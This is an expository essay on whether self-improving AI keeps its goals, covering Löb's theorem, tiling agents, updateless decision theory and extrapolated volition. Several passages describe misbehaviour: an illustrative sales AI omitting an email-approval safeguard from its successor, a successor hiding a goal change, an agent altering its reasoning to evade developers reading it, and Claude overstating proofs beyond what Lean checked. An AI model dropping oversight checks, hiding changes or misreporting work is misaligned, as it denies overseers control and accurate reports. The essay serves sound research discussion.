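Even a machine that wants to keep its goals may not know how. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) takes the familiar arguments that AI is a risk to people and applies them to an AI considering whether to improve itself. A more capable successor with different goals could be as dangerous to that AI as the AI is to people. Salib expects that machines able to improve themselves will probably recognise this and hold back. He allows for exceptions, such as a machine that can improve itself but cannot see the risk, or one that has solved the problem of controlling its successors. The first kind could lose its values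 by accident, even if it wanted to keep them.

Another reason to design for stability is that an AI does not protect safeguards that its goals don't include. Suppose a company's AI has the sole goal of increasing sales, and a separate program stops it from sending any email that an employee has not approved. The AI then designs its successor, scoring each design by expected sales. A successor without the email check would sell more, so the AI keeps the sales goal but leaves out the check. The satisficer's threshold can disappear in the same way, because the satisficer's goal is to have paper clips and doesn't include being easily satisfied.

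Designers could build a safeguard into the machine's goal, for example by subtracting utility whenever the machine deceives someone. Soares and Fallenstein expect such simple penalties to fail, because the machine would still have a reason to resist modification and would look for ways to do so that fell outside the technical definition of deception. They want a way of reasoning that gives the machine no incentive to deceive.

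Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, disputed the idea that people show a mind can change a great deal without such precautions and still keep its goals. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview he conducted for MIRI, he pointed out that people's values change fairly often, even though people hardly modify themselves at all. His own move from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism greatly changed how he handled evidence, but as far as anyone knows, his brain kept the same basic method of learning from rewards.

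Fallenstein added that even these changes of value are small. A committed environmentalist may come to think environmentalism misguided, but people do not become "triangularists" who feel a moral duty to make all everyday tools triangular. She thought that changing a mind's basic design could produce values that strange. If she is right, the fairly mild changes people go through are a poor guide to what could happen to a machine that redesigns itself.

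### Small losses over many revisions

Suppose each revision has a 0.999 probability of keeping some value, independently of the others. The probability that the value survives *n* revisions is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 99 percent for 10 revisions, 90 percent for 100, and 37 percent for 1,000. For 10,000 revisions, it is less than 1 in 20,000.

In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein said she wanted an AI to follow the same goals after "billions of rewrites". To be 99 percent sure of success, she said, it would be enough to keep the risk at each step below one in 100 billion, since risks of that size add up to at most 1 percent over a billion rewrites. She did not think experiments could provide so much confidence, because nobody can test beforehand how an early rewrite will turn out after the machine has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. She therefore turned to mathematical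 proof, although she expected a real machine to rely on probabilities as well.

The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on assuming that each revision carries the same independent risk. If the risk were 1 in 100 at the first revision and fell tenfold with each later one, the total would stay below 1.2 percent no matter how many revisions there were. A machine might achieve this if every version were much better than the last at checking its own changes.

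Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested another approach using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, designers could give the machine a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means that it has lost its values for good, and allow only revisions that do not lower its expected score. A revision can still be risky if a chance of improvement balances the risk. Under this rule, the expected score at any later time is at least as high as the present score. It also cannot be higher than the probability that the machine still has its values, because no score exceeds 1. A machine that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of never losing its values.

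Fallenstein accepted that this would sometimes allow slightly larger risks, but she thought the machine would still need extremely high confidence at most steps. The method also requires finding a score for how secure a machine's values are and estimating how each revision will affect that score.

### Christiano's dissent

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is not convinced that stable self-improvement is an especially important problem for AI safety. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the reference site Arbital, he imagines an agent A that shares people's values, represented by a utility function U, and can estimate any quantity as well as people can. A is deciding whether to build another agent, B, so it must estimate the expected value of U if B exists. Since A makes no predictable errors in its estimates, it will give B's existence the right weight.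 If B also maximises U, A will understand that B's existence tends to be good.

On this view, judging a successor is a special case of ordinary reasoning under uncertainty. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that they can safely delegate what remains to a human-level AI. He would rather spend the effort on other parts of AI safety.

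Christiano also thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system more than thirteen times as efficient, and by then the machine's ability to design AI has made the earlier work obsolete. He suggests the relevant number is at most in the tens. If each revision had a 0.999 chance of preserving a value, the value would survive 30 revisions about 97 percent of the time.

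Each of those revisions might contain thousands of smaller edits, but Christiano replies that related changes tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 edits all depend on the same method of checking, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that the method is flawed and allows a value to be lost. The value then has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving all the edits, compared with 37 percent if each edit had a separate, independent 0.1 percent chance of losing it. Correlation makes a long series of edits safer in this example, but it also means that a single flaw could affect every later version.

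Christiano expects the worst kind of flaw to be rare, because it would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goals, giving the new machine a motive to hide the change. Earlier versions could watch their successors at work and check that each change did what it should. He does think careful developers might fall behind competitors who let their systems' values change. Solving the problem early could save the careful developers some time, but he doubts it would save much.

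Soares and Fallenstein accept part of this. They think people could leave some of the design work to early smarter-than-human systems, provided that people can trust the research those systems do. They grant that an agent that reasoned perfectly under uncertainty would reason well about its successors. But they want to check its reasoning about successors separately, because the agent's designers are fallible and so much depends on that reasoning. They add that it is risky to delegate a task before understanding what the task is. It would have been hard, for example, to ask a machine to "find good ways to update probabilities" before anyone understood Bayesian reasoning.

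Christiano assumes that agent A shares people's values, and Yudkowsky's point about mistakes that do not correct themselves applies to this assumption. If A's utility function is slightly wrong, A will choose a B that keeps the error, even if it estimates the effects of building B perfectly. Christiano has a good answer to a similar worry about reasoning. If designers leave out a useful pattern of inference, he expects a capable machine to adopt it anyway, because it leads to correct predictions. But a mistaken terminal value need not lead to any false predictions, so the machine could keep improving its picture of the world without finding the error.

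Christiano could reply that this is a reason to get the first machine's values right, which is the work he wants to do. *The AI AI safety problem* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by induction. It argues that a safe first AI will not improve itself until it has a way to keep its successor safe, and neither will any later AI in the chain, so people need to solve only the first step, at about human level. The post adds that a machine's values may be easier to preserve than a person's, because its value function may be much simpler. This helps little if the machine is meant to preserve human values, which are not simple.

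Christiano argues persuasively that stable self-improvement is not a separate problem once a machine has the right values and reasons well about its successors. His agent A still meets the requirement for stability, so the dispute is over whether people need a theory of stability before they build such a machine. That depends largely on whether people would notice mistakes in the machine's values while they could still correct them. Christiano expects that observing the machine closely through a few dozen changes would catch most of them. Fallenstein worried about a mistake that would have no visible effect until the machine was far more powerful than anything its designers could test.

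## Formal work on agents that trust their successors

In 2003, before Fallenstein turned to proof, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as a machine that searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor like itself.

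The researchers were looking for properties that tile. A property tiles if it persists through a chain of successors, like a single tile repeated across a floor, because no agent in the chain wants to change it.

### An agent that acts only on proof

The simplest agent in the paper has a goal G, which it either reaches or doesn't. It takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action leads to G. Otherwise it does nothing. Any action with such a proof will do, so the agent doesn't look for the best one.

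In one example, the world contains two registers that each hold a number, and the goal is for the numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. An agent that can write to the registers can easily meet the goal by writing 2 and 6, and the proof takes two lines of arithmetic.

Suppose that this agent, the parent, would rather build a successor to do the writing. The successor will use the same axioms and the same rule. The parent must follow its own rule too, so before it builds anything it needs a proof that building the successor leads to G. Its reasoning would go like this:

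1. The successor's program lets it write a pair of numbers only if it has proved in T that writing them leads to G.
2. So if the successor writes a pair, T proves that writing that pair leads to G.
3. So if the successor writes a pair, writing that pair does lead to G.

The parent can tell from the successor's program that T proves the successor's actions lead to G. To conclude that they do lead to G, the parent also needs the premise that whatever T proves is true. Most people would make this inference without noticing it.

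If the parent knew that the successor would write 2 and 6, it could do the arithmetic itself and would not need the premise, but it would then have done the successor's work. The parent could instead build a successor that adds and multiplies the numbers before writing them, and confirm that this is the right test. This would work for two registers, but few goals have such a simple test.

### Löb's theorem

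The parent reasons in T, so it needs T to prove that T's own proofs are reliable. Let φ be any statement, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". The parent needs □φ → φ whenever φ has the form "writing this pair leads to G". The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is available only for statements that T can already prove:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

The symbol ⊢ also means "proves", but it is used to make statements about T from outside T. In words, if T proves that φ is true whenever T can prove φ, then T proves φ. The theorem holds for any T that contains ordinary arithmetic.

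Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. Since L implies □L → φ, there is also a proof of □L → φ.
2. T can check proofs, so if there is a proof of L, there is a proof that there is one.
3. Putting these together, if there is a proof of L, there is a proof of φ.
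4. By the assumption, a proof of φ guarantees φ. So if there is a proof of L, then φ.
5. That conclusion is L itself, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check that it has proved L, and by step 4 it follows that φ.

This holds even when φ is false. Suppose φ is the statement that 3 × 5 = 12, which T can disprove. If T could also prove that φ would be true if T proved it, then T would prove φ and contradict itself. So if the parent's axioms are consistent, the parent cannot prove even that its successor will never "prove" that 3 × 5 = 12. The parent can't prove this about its own future proofs either, so the problem doesn't come from a defect in the successor.

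Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

### Why trust runs out

A parent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T+1 be the theory T with the added assumption that everything T proves is true, let T+2 be T+1 with the same assumption about T+1, and so on. A parent that uses T+3 can approve a successor that uses T+2, which can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. That last agent cannot approve any successor in the series. A parent that starts with T+1000 can have a thousand generations of successors, but the last one uses T and has the same limit.

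A parent that adopts all of these assumptions at once faces the same problem. It can approve a successor that uses T+*n* for any finite *n*, but it has to choose a particular *n*, and each later successor must again use a weaker theory than its parent. Logicians can label still stronger theories with larger infinite numbers, called ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

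The successors would also get worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever the order of the cuts. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for a hydra of any particular height, but not for all heights together. Adding the assumption that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true makes the general proof possible. A machine that gave up one such assumption with each rewrite could prove less each time.

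### Ways round the obstacle

One possible repair fails because it makes the agent approve every action. The agent would approve an action if the action is safe, or if T proves that the agent would approve it. This rule guarantees that if T proves an action is approved, then it is approved. That is the premise of Löb's theorem, so T proves that every action is approved, even though it seems that a chain of approvals must end in a proof of safety.

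Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two constructions that avoid the obstacle. One is an infinite series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which assumes that the next is reliable. By itself, this would fail because raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ would therefore prove its own reliability and, by Löb's theorem, every other statement.

The construction therefore has T*ₙ* assume that T*ₙ*₊₁ is reliable, provided that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. (Logicians can encode any proof as a number.) An agent using T₀ can check this condition for any particular *n* and then trust its successor. But it cannot prove that the condition holds for every *n*, so it cannot raise all the indices at once. The agents can keep building successors forever, and none of them has to use axioms weaker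 than T.

The drawback is that an agent with these axioms can trust its successors only because it also believes that ZF set theory is inconsistent. T₀ proves that if the condition held for every *n*, T₀ would be inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some *n*, which means that ZF contains a contradiction.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds a whole number *k* to the axioms without fixing its value. It also adds the assumption that if *k* is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves is true when *k* is replaced with *k* − 1. If a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for at least *k* − 1 steps.

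This assumption causes no contradiction for any whole number *k*. It has no content when *k* is 0, and if the axioms are true when *k* is *n*, they are also true when *k* is *n* + 1. People outside the system can therefore see that the agent's actions are safe for as many steps as they like. The agent cannot see this, because it never learns what *k* is, and it isn't clear what the number would mean to an agent that really believed these axioms. The two constructions show that Löb's theorem does not rule out trust between equals, though Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer neither as a realistic set of beliefs for a machine.

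Researchers have kept looking for a less peculiar solution. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) reports that basic tiling seems to work if an agent does not try to prove that an action is safe, and only proves that a proof of its safety will exist later. Payor notes that someone else had suggested the idea 13 years earlier. The register parent can prove that its successor will have a proof before it writes anything. Someone still has to infer from the existence of a proof that what it proves is true, but people who trust T can do that from outside T, where Löb's theorem does not block the inference.

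*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on self-improving language models, takes Löb's theorem to forbid full certification of a successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Neither theorem prevents a machine from checking a particular change, especially one designed to be easy to check. But small errors can add up over many periods, so approximate trust is much less than Fallenstein wanted.

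### Trusting a successor without predicting it

Under what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, a parent should be able to approve a successor without knowing in advance what it will do. The parent therefore can't rely on predicting the successor's actions, which would remove the need to trust its proofs. In MIRI's January 2015 report on Vingean reflection, Fallenstein and Soares argued that formal models of self-improvement should respect this principle. The parent's confidence must then come from knowing how the successor makes decisions, much as Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to play well without predicting its moves.

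Bayesian decision theory can't represent an agent that trusts a successor it can't fully predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that the theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If such an agent knows that its future actions will be rational, it also knows which plan it will follow. It can predict its successor in full, but only because the theory ignores the limits that make successors worth building. Proof-based agents, however, can know that a successor will act only on proofs without knowing what it will prove, so Fallenstein and Soares thought them the best model available.

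However, proof-based agents are a poor model of an agent that wants the best outcome it can get, because such an agent has to compare risky options and will rarely have a proof that any of them succeeds. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results on Vingean reflection apply only to limited kinds of decision-making, such as satisficing.

### Trust between moments of one agent

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for tiling results about agents that maximise expected utility. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that any such agent tiles.

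Demski and colleagues divide an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones, at least with respect to changes in those properties.

This kind of trust always depends on which changes the agent could make. Someone who could only delete a colleague's spreadsheet or leave it alone might leave it alone, but still want to correct a cell if they could.

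A desirable property seldom tiles by itself. Suppose a machine is honest because of how it weighs the consequences of lying. Its honesty will last only if it continues to weigh them that way. Any property that the argument for tiling relies on must itself tile, so researchers usually have to study an agent's whole design rather than one safeguard at a time.

The definition does not require the two moments to belong to the same agent, and Demski and colleagues see four uses for it:

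- **An AI trusting an AI.** A machine that trusts its later versions has no motive to remove their safeguards.
- **Any agent trusting itself.** A decision theory that recommends replacing itself is in some sense inconsistent, so tiling can serve as a test of rationality. Causal decision theory fails this test.
- **A person trusting an AI.** If people built a machine according to some proposal, would they later have reason to wish they had built it differently?
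- **An AI trusting a person.** A machine that trusts people in this sense is content to let them make their own choices, including the choice to modify it or shut it down.

They think people's trust in AI may matter even more than an AI's trust in its successors, because thinking about what would justify human trust helps determine which properties are good, while trust between AIs helps preserve those properties. They also admit that theorems about tiling are far from yielding practical advice on any of the four.

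### A proof for agents that plan everything at once

Their theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45, on average, and refusing was worth nothing, so the UDT agent pays.

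Such an agent should have little need to make commitments, because it already behaves as if it had made them. For example, it would repay a loan without first rewriting itself to do so, as a causal decision theorist would have to.

No agent could tile in every possible world, because some worlds might punish it for staying as it is. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. A fair world could punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

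To make this exact, they define a policy π as a plan that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to make certain choices in other situations. The effective policy, eff(π), produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. If π has a robot change its circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it make the same movements without changing anything, and then act as the altered robot would have. The fairness assumption is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

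UDT 1.1, the later of Dai's two versions, compares complete policies and picks the one with the highest expected utility. The theorem takes only a few lines:

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification.
2. The policy eff(π) includes none, and its outward behaviour is the same.
3. By fairness, EU(π) = EU(eff(π)).
4. So whatever the agent could gain by modifying itself, it could gain equally well without doing so, and it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

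The theorem establishes reflective consistency but not reflective stability. An agent that does not strictly prefer to change may still be indifferent, and an indifferent agent, like the satisficer, might modify itself. A designer could address this by adding a rule that the agent does not modify itself when its options tie.

Fairness is harder to arrange. Developers who read a machine's reasoning, and retrain it if they dislike what they find, are responding to how it thinks. The machine could then do better by changing how it thinks than by acting as if it had changed, and the theorem does not rule this out.

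Demski and colleagues instead object that, because UDT 1.1 settles every choice in one calculation, the agent at one moment never has to trust itself at another. They also consider the result unrealistic, because nobody could build a powerful agent that works out in advance what to do in every situation. Real agents must do some new thinking when a situation arises, and they cannot know beforehand where that thinking will lead. The theorem proves trust for an agent that can work out its later choices in advance, which is the case the Vingean principle was supposed to exclude.

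### Choosing one action at a time

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chooses a single action for the situation the agent is in and leaves its other choices for later. This is more realistic, but it can leave an agent badly coordinated with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. The better plan is to press green both times. But if the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, it presses red, because pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5, or $4, and pressing green is worth only 0.2 × $10, or $2.

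An agent that foresaw such trouble would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The simplest way is to assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own actions. The theorem follows quickly, but Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its own decisions are good.

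Their next theorem requires more actual reasoning from the agent. Suppose that a self-modification *m* forces the agent to make the choice *c* in one other situation and has no further effect on its choices. Let *m*′ be the action of pretending to carry out *m*. The agent can then compare its options as follows:

EU(*m*) = EU(*m*′, with *c* as the other choice)

≤ EU(the best available pair of choices)

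≤ EU(the best choice now, with the other choice left to UDT 1.0)

= EU(the best choice now)

None of the choices compared with *m* on the last three lines is a self-modification "now". The first equality is a finer version of fairness. The last equality holds because the agent already knows that it will use UDT 1.0 in the other situation, so being told this changes nothing. The agent does not need to know what it will choose there, and in this respect the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle.

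The weak point is the step from the best pair to the pair that the agent will choose. Part of this step assumes that coordination problems like the one with the buttons don't arise. The rest depends on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, under which the agent expects its own rule to do at least as well as the best pair. To be that confident, the agent must know how valuable its other choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

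They also describe their limit on self-modification as severe. A machine that retrains itself changes what it does in a vast number of situations, not just one. They expect later theorems can relax the limit but will have to keep some version of it for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can never learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

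### Agents that learn to trust themselves

Both the faith in future choices and the ideal Bayesian's logical omniscience leave out the time that thinking takes. Demski and colleagues hope to do better with logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others published in 2016. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats these probabilities as market prices and adjusts them over time so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from mistakes in the prices.

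Early prices in such a market can be almost arbitrary. This is a serious problem for an updateless agent, which is designed to act as its earliest self would have chosen, because that self has done very little reasoning.

In a variation on the coin toss, the coin is biased to an unknown degree and the predictor shows the agent some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only how the agent would act after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right. Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats the results of its own thinking in the same way, using them except where it would have been better off committing beforehand. They have some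 conjectures about how to build one but no theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* first relaxes the assumption about future choices by allowing the agent's estimate to fall short by some amount ε. This shortfall does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent may prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. The paper then shows that, under certain conditions, the average shortfall tends to zero for an agent that makes decisions over many rounds and learns from the results.

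One such condition is that the agent can infer nothing about its choice in one situation from its choice in another. Alternatively, the agent can commit to keep trying every combination of choices, but less and less often. It does not have to make irreversible self-modifications to do this because, by fairness, it can learn their value by acting as it would after making them. An agent with only one decision to make cannot use this method.

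This guarantee is limited because the average can tend to zero even if the agent strongly prefers to modify itself in infinitely many rounds. For example, if it has that preference in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, only seven of the first million rounds are affected and the average is tiny. Yet one round is enough for a permanent change. The theorem also assumes that a modification affects a single choice and that the agent has the same market of beliefs before and after. A real successor might form beliefs of its own, a case the paper leaves open.

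Demski has meanwhile relaxed the assumption in *Understanding Trust* that self-modifications are a special class of actions whose effects are certain. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), in which any action might disrupt the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. It fits physical machines better, since a robot can damage its own processor by accident, such as by falling downstairs, as well as by deliberately modifying it.

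Since then Demski has moved away from perfecting decision theory. According to MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, Demski now plans to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and Demski wants to know when the first should trust the second.

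In the 2026 post *What Comes with Cheap Math*, Demski describes two months of work on this with Anson Berns and the AI model Claude, which wrote proofs for the proof checker Lean. Several times, Demski found a large gap between what Claude had claimed in English and what Lean had verified. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether its assumptions describe the real world. Demski lists several ways in which they do not, such as the formal model's omission of updateless reasoning and of self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction helps to bring about what it predicts.

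### The utility function in the proofs

Each of these theorems concerns a way of making decisions and takes the agent's goal as given. In the proof for UDT 1.1, the same utility function appears on both sides of the equation, and the proof holds whatever that function is. An agent whose utility function counted the grains of sand on Boracay, or scored outcomes by the moral code of ancient Syracuse, would still have no reason to prefer a different way of deciding.

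The same is true of the register agent. Suppose its designers want the numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12, but forget to specify the product. The agent can write 3 and 5 with a valid proof, and every successor it trusts can do the same. None of the constructions that avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem would restore the missing condition.

A guarantee that a system will keep its goals does not prevent its results from getting worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* contains a theorem about a system that improves itself according to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers care about. The system's true score can fall because of the gap between the proxy and the real objective, even though the system never modifies its goals.

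These limits matter most when a person must decide whether to trust a machine. The theorems use a single utility function U to represent preferences at both the earlier and the later moment, but a person may not know her own U and may expect to revise it. Demski gives this as another reason for the current project on how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions when they are unsure of the answers.

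## What counts as moral growth in people

Someone who expects to revise her values cannot give a machine a finished utility function. In his 2004 plan for a Friendly AI, Yudkowsky proposed that the machine work instead from her extrapolated volition, which is what she would want if she knew more, had thought more and had grown further.

### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's simplest example has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A, because Fred chose it only by mistake. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

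The plan applies the same idea to all of humanity, with four conditions. The first is that people "knew more", which corrects mistakes like Fred's. The second is that they "thought faster". Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might think of a much simpler way after another week, and prefer it. For Yudkowsky, this condition covers thinking better as well as longer.

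The third condition is that we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up this justification. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

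Fred's hatred and his wish to be rid of it are both real, but Yudkowsky sides with the wish. He distinguishes the "human", what people are, from the "humane", what they wish they were. This works for Fred because his wish is kinder than his hatred. But if a man despised his own soft heart and wished he could kill without flinching, the same condition would count against his pity. Yudkowsky assumes that what people wish they were is better than what they are, at least when they know more and have thought longer.

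The last condition is that people "had grown up farther together". People don't develop in isolation, so the machine has to predict how they would influence one another. Yudkowsky hopes these influences will include the social forces that make people nicer.

He measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the person now. Box B is a short distance from Fred's decision, because Fred would agree at once. Sparing Steve is a medium distance away, because Fred might need a long education before he agreed, though it would seem obvious to him afterwards. At a long distance, Fred would find his own volition incomprehensible.

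Yudkowsky doesn't think people should extrapolate a friend's wishes more than a short distance when acting on the friend's behalf, because people are bad at extrapolating and too ready to interfere in other people's lives. He would let a machine extrapolate further, particularly when it is preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

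Extrapolating only a short distance would not be enough to include moral growth. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate far enough to find today's equivalent of slavery, which might be the caging of chimpanzees. Most people would need more than a quick explanation to agree that such a familiar practice is a crime.

For the same reason, Yudkowsky hesitates to give people today a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Most abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone but disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge could catch a disastrous mistake, but might also reject an improvement because it was shocking.

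### A long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill would leave more of moral growth to people themselves. They have proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe from catastrophe, would work out what is worth doing before taking steps it could not undo, perhaps including settling other star systems. Ord asks only that people be confident enough before each irreversible step, not that they wait for final answers. MacAskill thinks a full long reflection may be too much to hope for, and would accept a world that keeps its options open and lets societies try different ways of living.

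A long reflection avoids the risk that a machine will wrongly predict how people would grow, but people who live through centuries of change can change for bad reasons. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's plan, raises this objection to asking an AI what civilisation would think in a thousand years. By then, everyone might have tried to modify their own brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss.

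Both plans therefore need a way to distinguish growth from other changes. Arbital suggests counting changes that would come from learning new facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. As an example of the last, someone who wants to outlaw green shoes might think he is acting out of goodness, but would change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions that showed a great deal of bitterness towards people who wear them. Arbital also mentions greater self-control, but notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

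### Three people who changed

A plantation owner argues about slavery with a neighbour for years, reads what people who escaped it have written, and in the end frees everyone he holds. A woman with no religion starts going to church with a friend after her father dies, and two years later worship matters more to her than her career. A man listens all day at work to a radio station whose presenters say every hour that a local minority is dirty and treacherous, and after a few years he wants them all deported.

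Most people would say the plantation owner has grown and the radio listener has not. They would disagree about the churchgoer, largely depending on their own religion. A good test of moral growth should at least get the first two right.

One possible test is whether the earlier self would have endorsed the change. The radio listener would once have been ashamed of what he became, so the test correctly rejects his change. But the plantation owner, like the slaveholder in ancient Syracuse, would have refused a pill that changed him the way he later changed, and the churchgoer might have laughed at the idea. A test that rejects all three changes is close to the rule a goal-preserving machine follows, and it leaves hardly any room for growth.

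The test becomes more lenient if the earlier self can hear the reasons for the change before judging it. The plantation owner's change might then pass, but so might the change the radio station caused, because the station also persuaded people with reasons.

Another test is whether the later self endorses the change, as all three people do. *Choosing for changing selves I* describes a difficulty with this for someone deciding whether to have a child. Her choice should depend on her values, but she may expect parenthood to change them, and it isn't clear whether she should use her present values or her later ones. If the later values decide, any change passes as long as it also changes the person's judgment of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that if he could brainwash people into caring only about paper clips, he could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as an awakening.

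Whole societies can be misled in the same way. Suppose a society's values lie on a line and move one unit left or right at random in each generation. The typical (root mean square) distance between today's values and those of *k* generations ago is √*k* units, which is four units for sixteen generations ago and two for four generations ago. People looking back would see their ancestors' values getting closer to their own and might well call this progress, although the changes were random.

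Researchers who study chatbots already have to apply some test of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, has coding rules for cases where an AI distorts a user's value judgments. The rules exclude "genuine moral learning", where a user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents their own values. They also exclude cases where someone's values shift naturally after the AI corrects a factual mistake.

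An experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests that a user's own feeling of having grown morally is weak evidence that they have. Chatbots discussed moral vignettes with participants and tried to make some participants stricter and others more lenient. Participants rated how immoral the behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved at three points in time, and the changes in their ratings lasted. They rated the persuasive chatbots about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one, so the researchers infer that most participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

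That inference is indirect, because someone can notice an attempt at persuasion without finding it unusually convincing. If the inference is right, people can sincerely feel that a view is their own without knowing where it came from.

### Legitimate change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, suggests looking at how a change in values came about. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays from 2023, she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures, and uses it to describe how a value changed, whether or not the new value is good.

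In one of Ammann's examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He listens carefully for several weeks, goes to concerts and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Only Daniel's change is legitimate. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each of them directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

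She is less sure about Finley, whose recommendation feed offers one jazz video after another until Finley is obsessed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but the algorithm probably serves the company's revenue more than Finley's curiosity, and it may encourage compulsive viewing.

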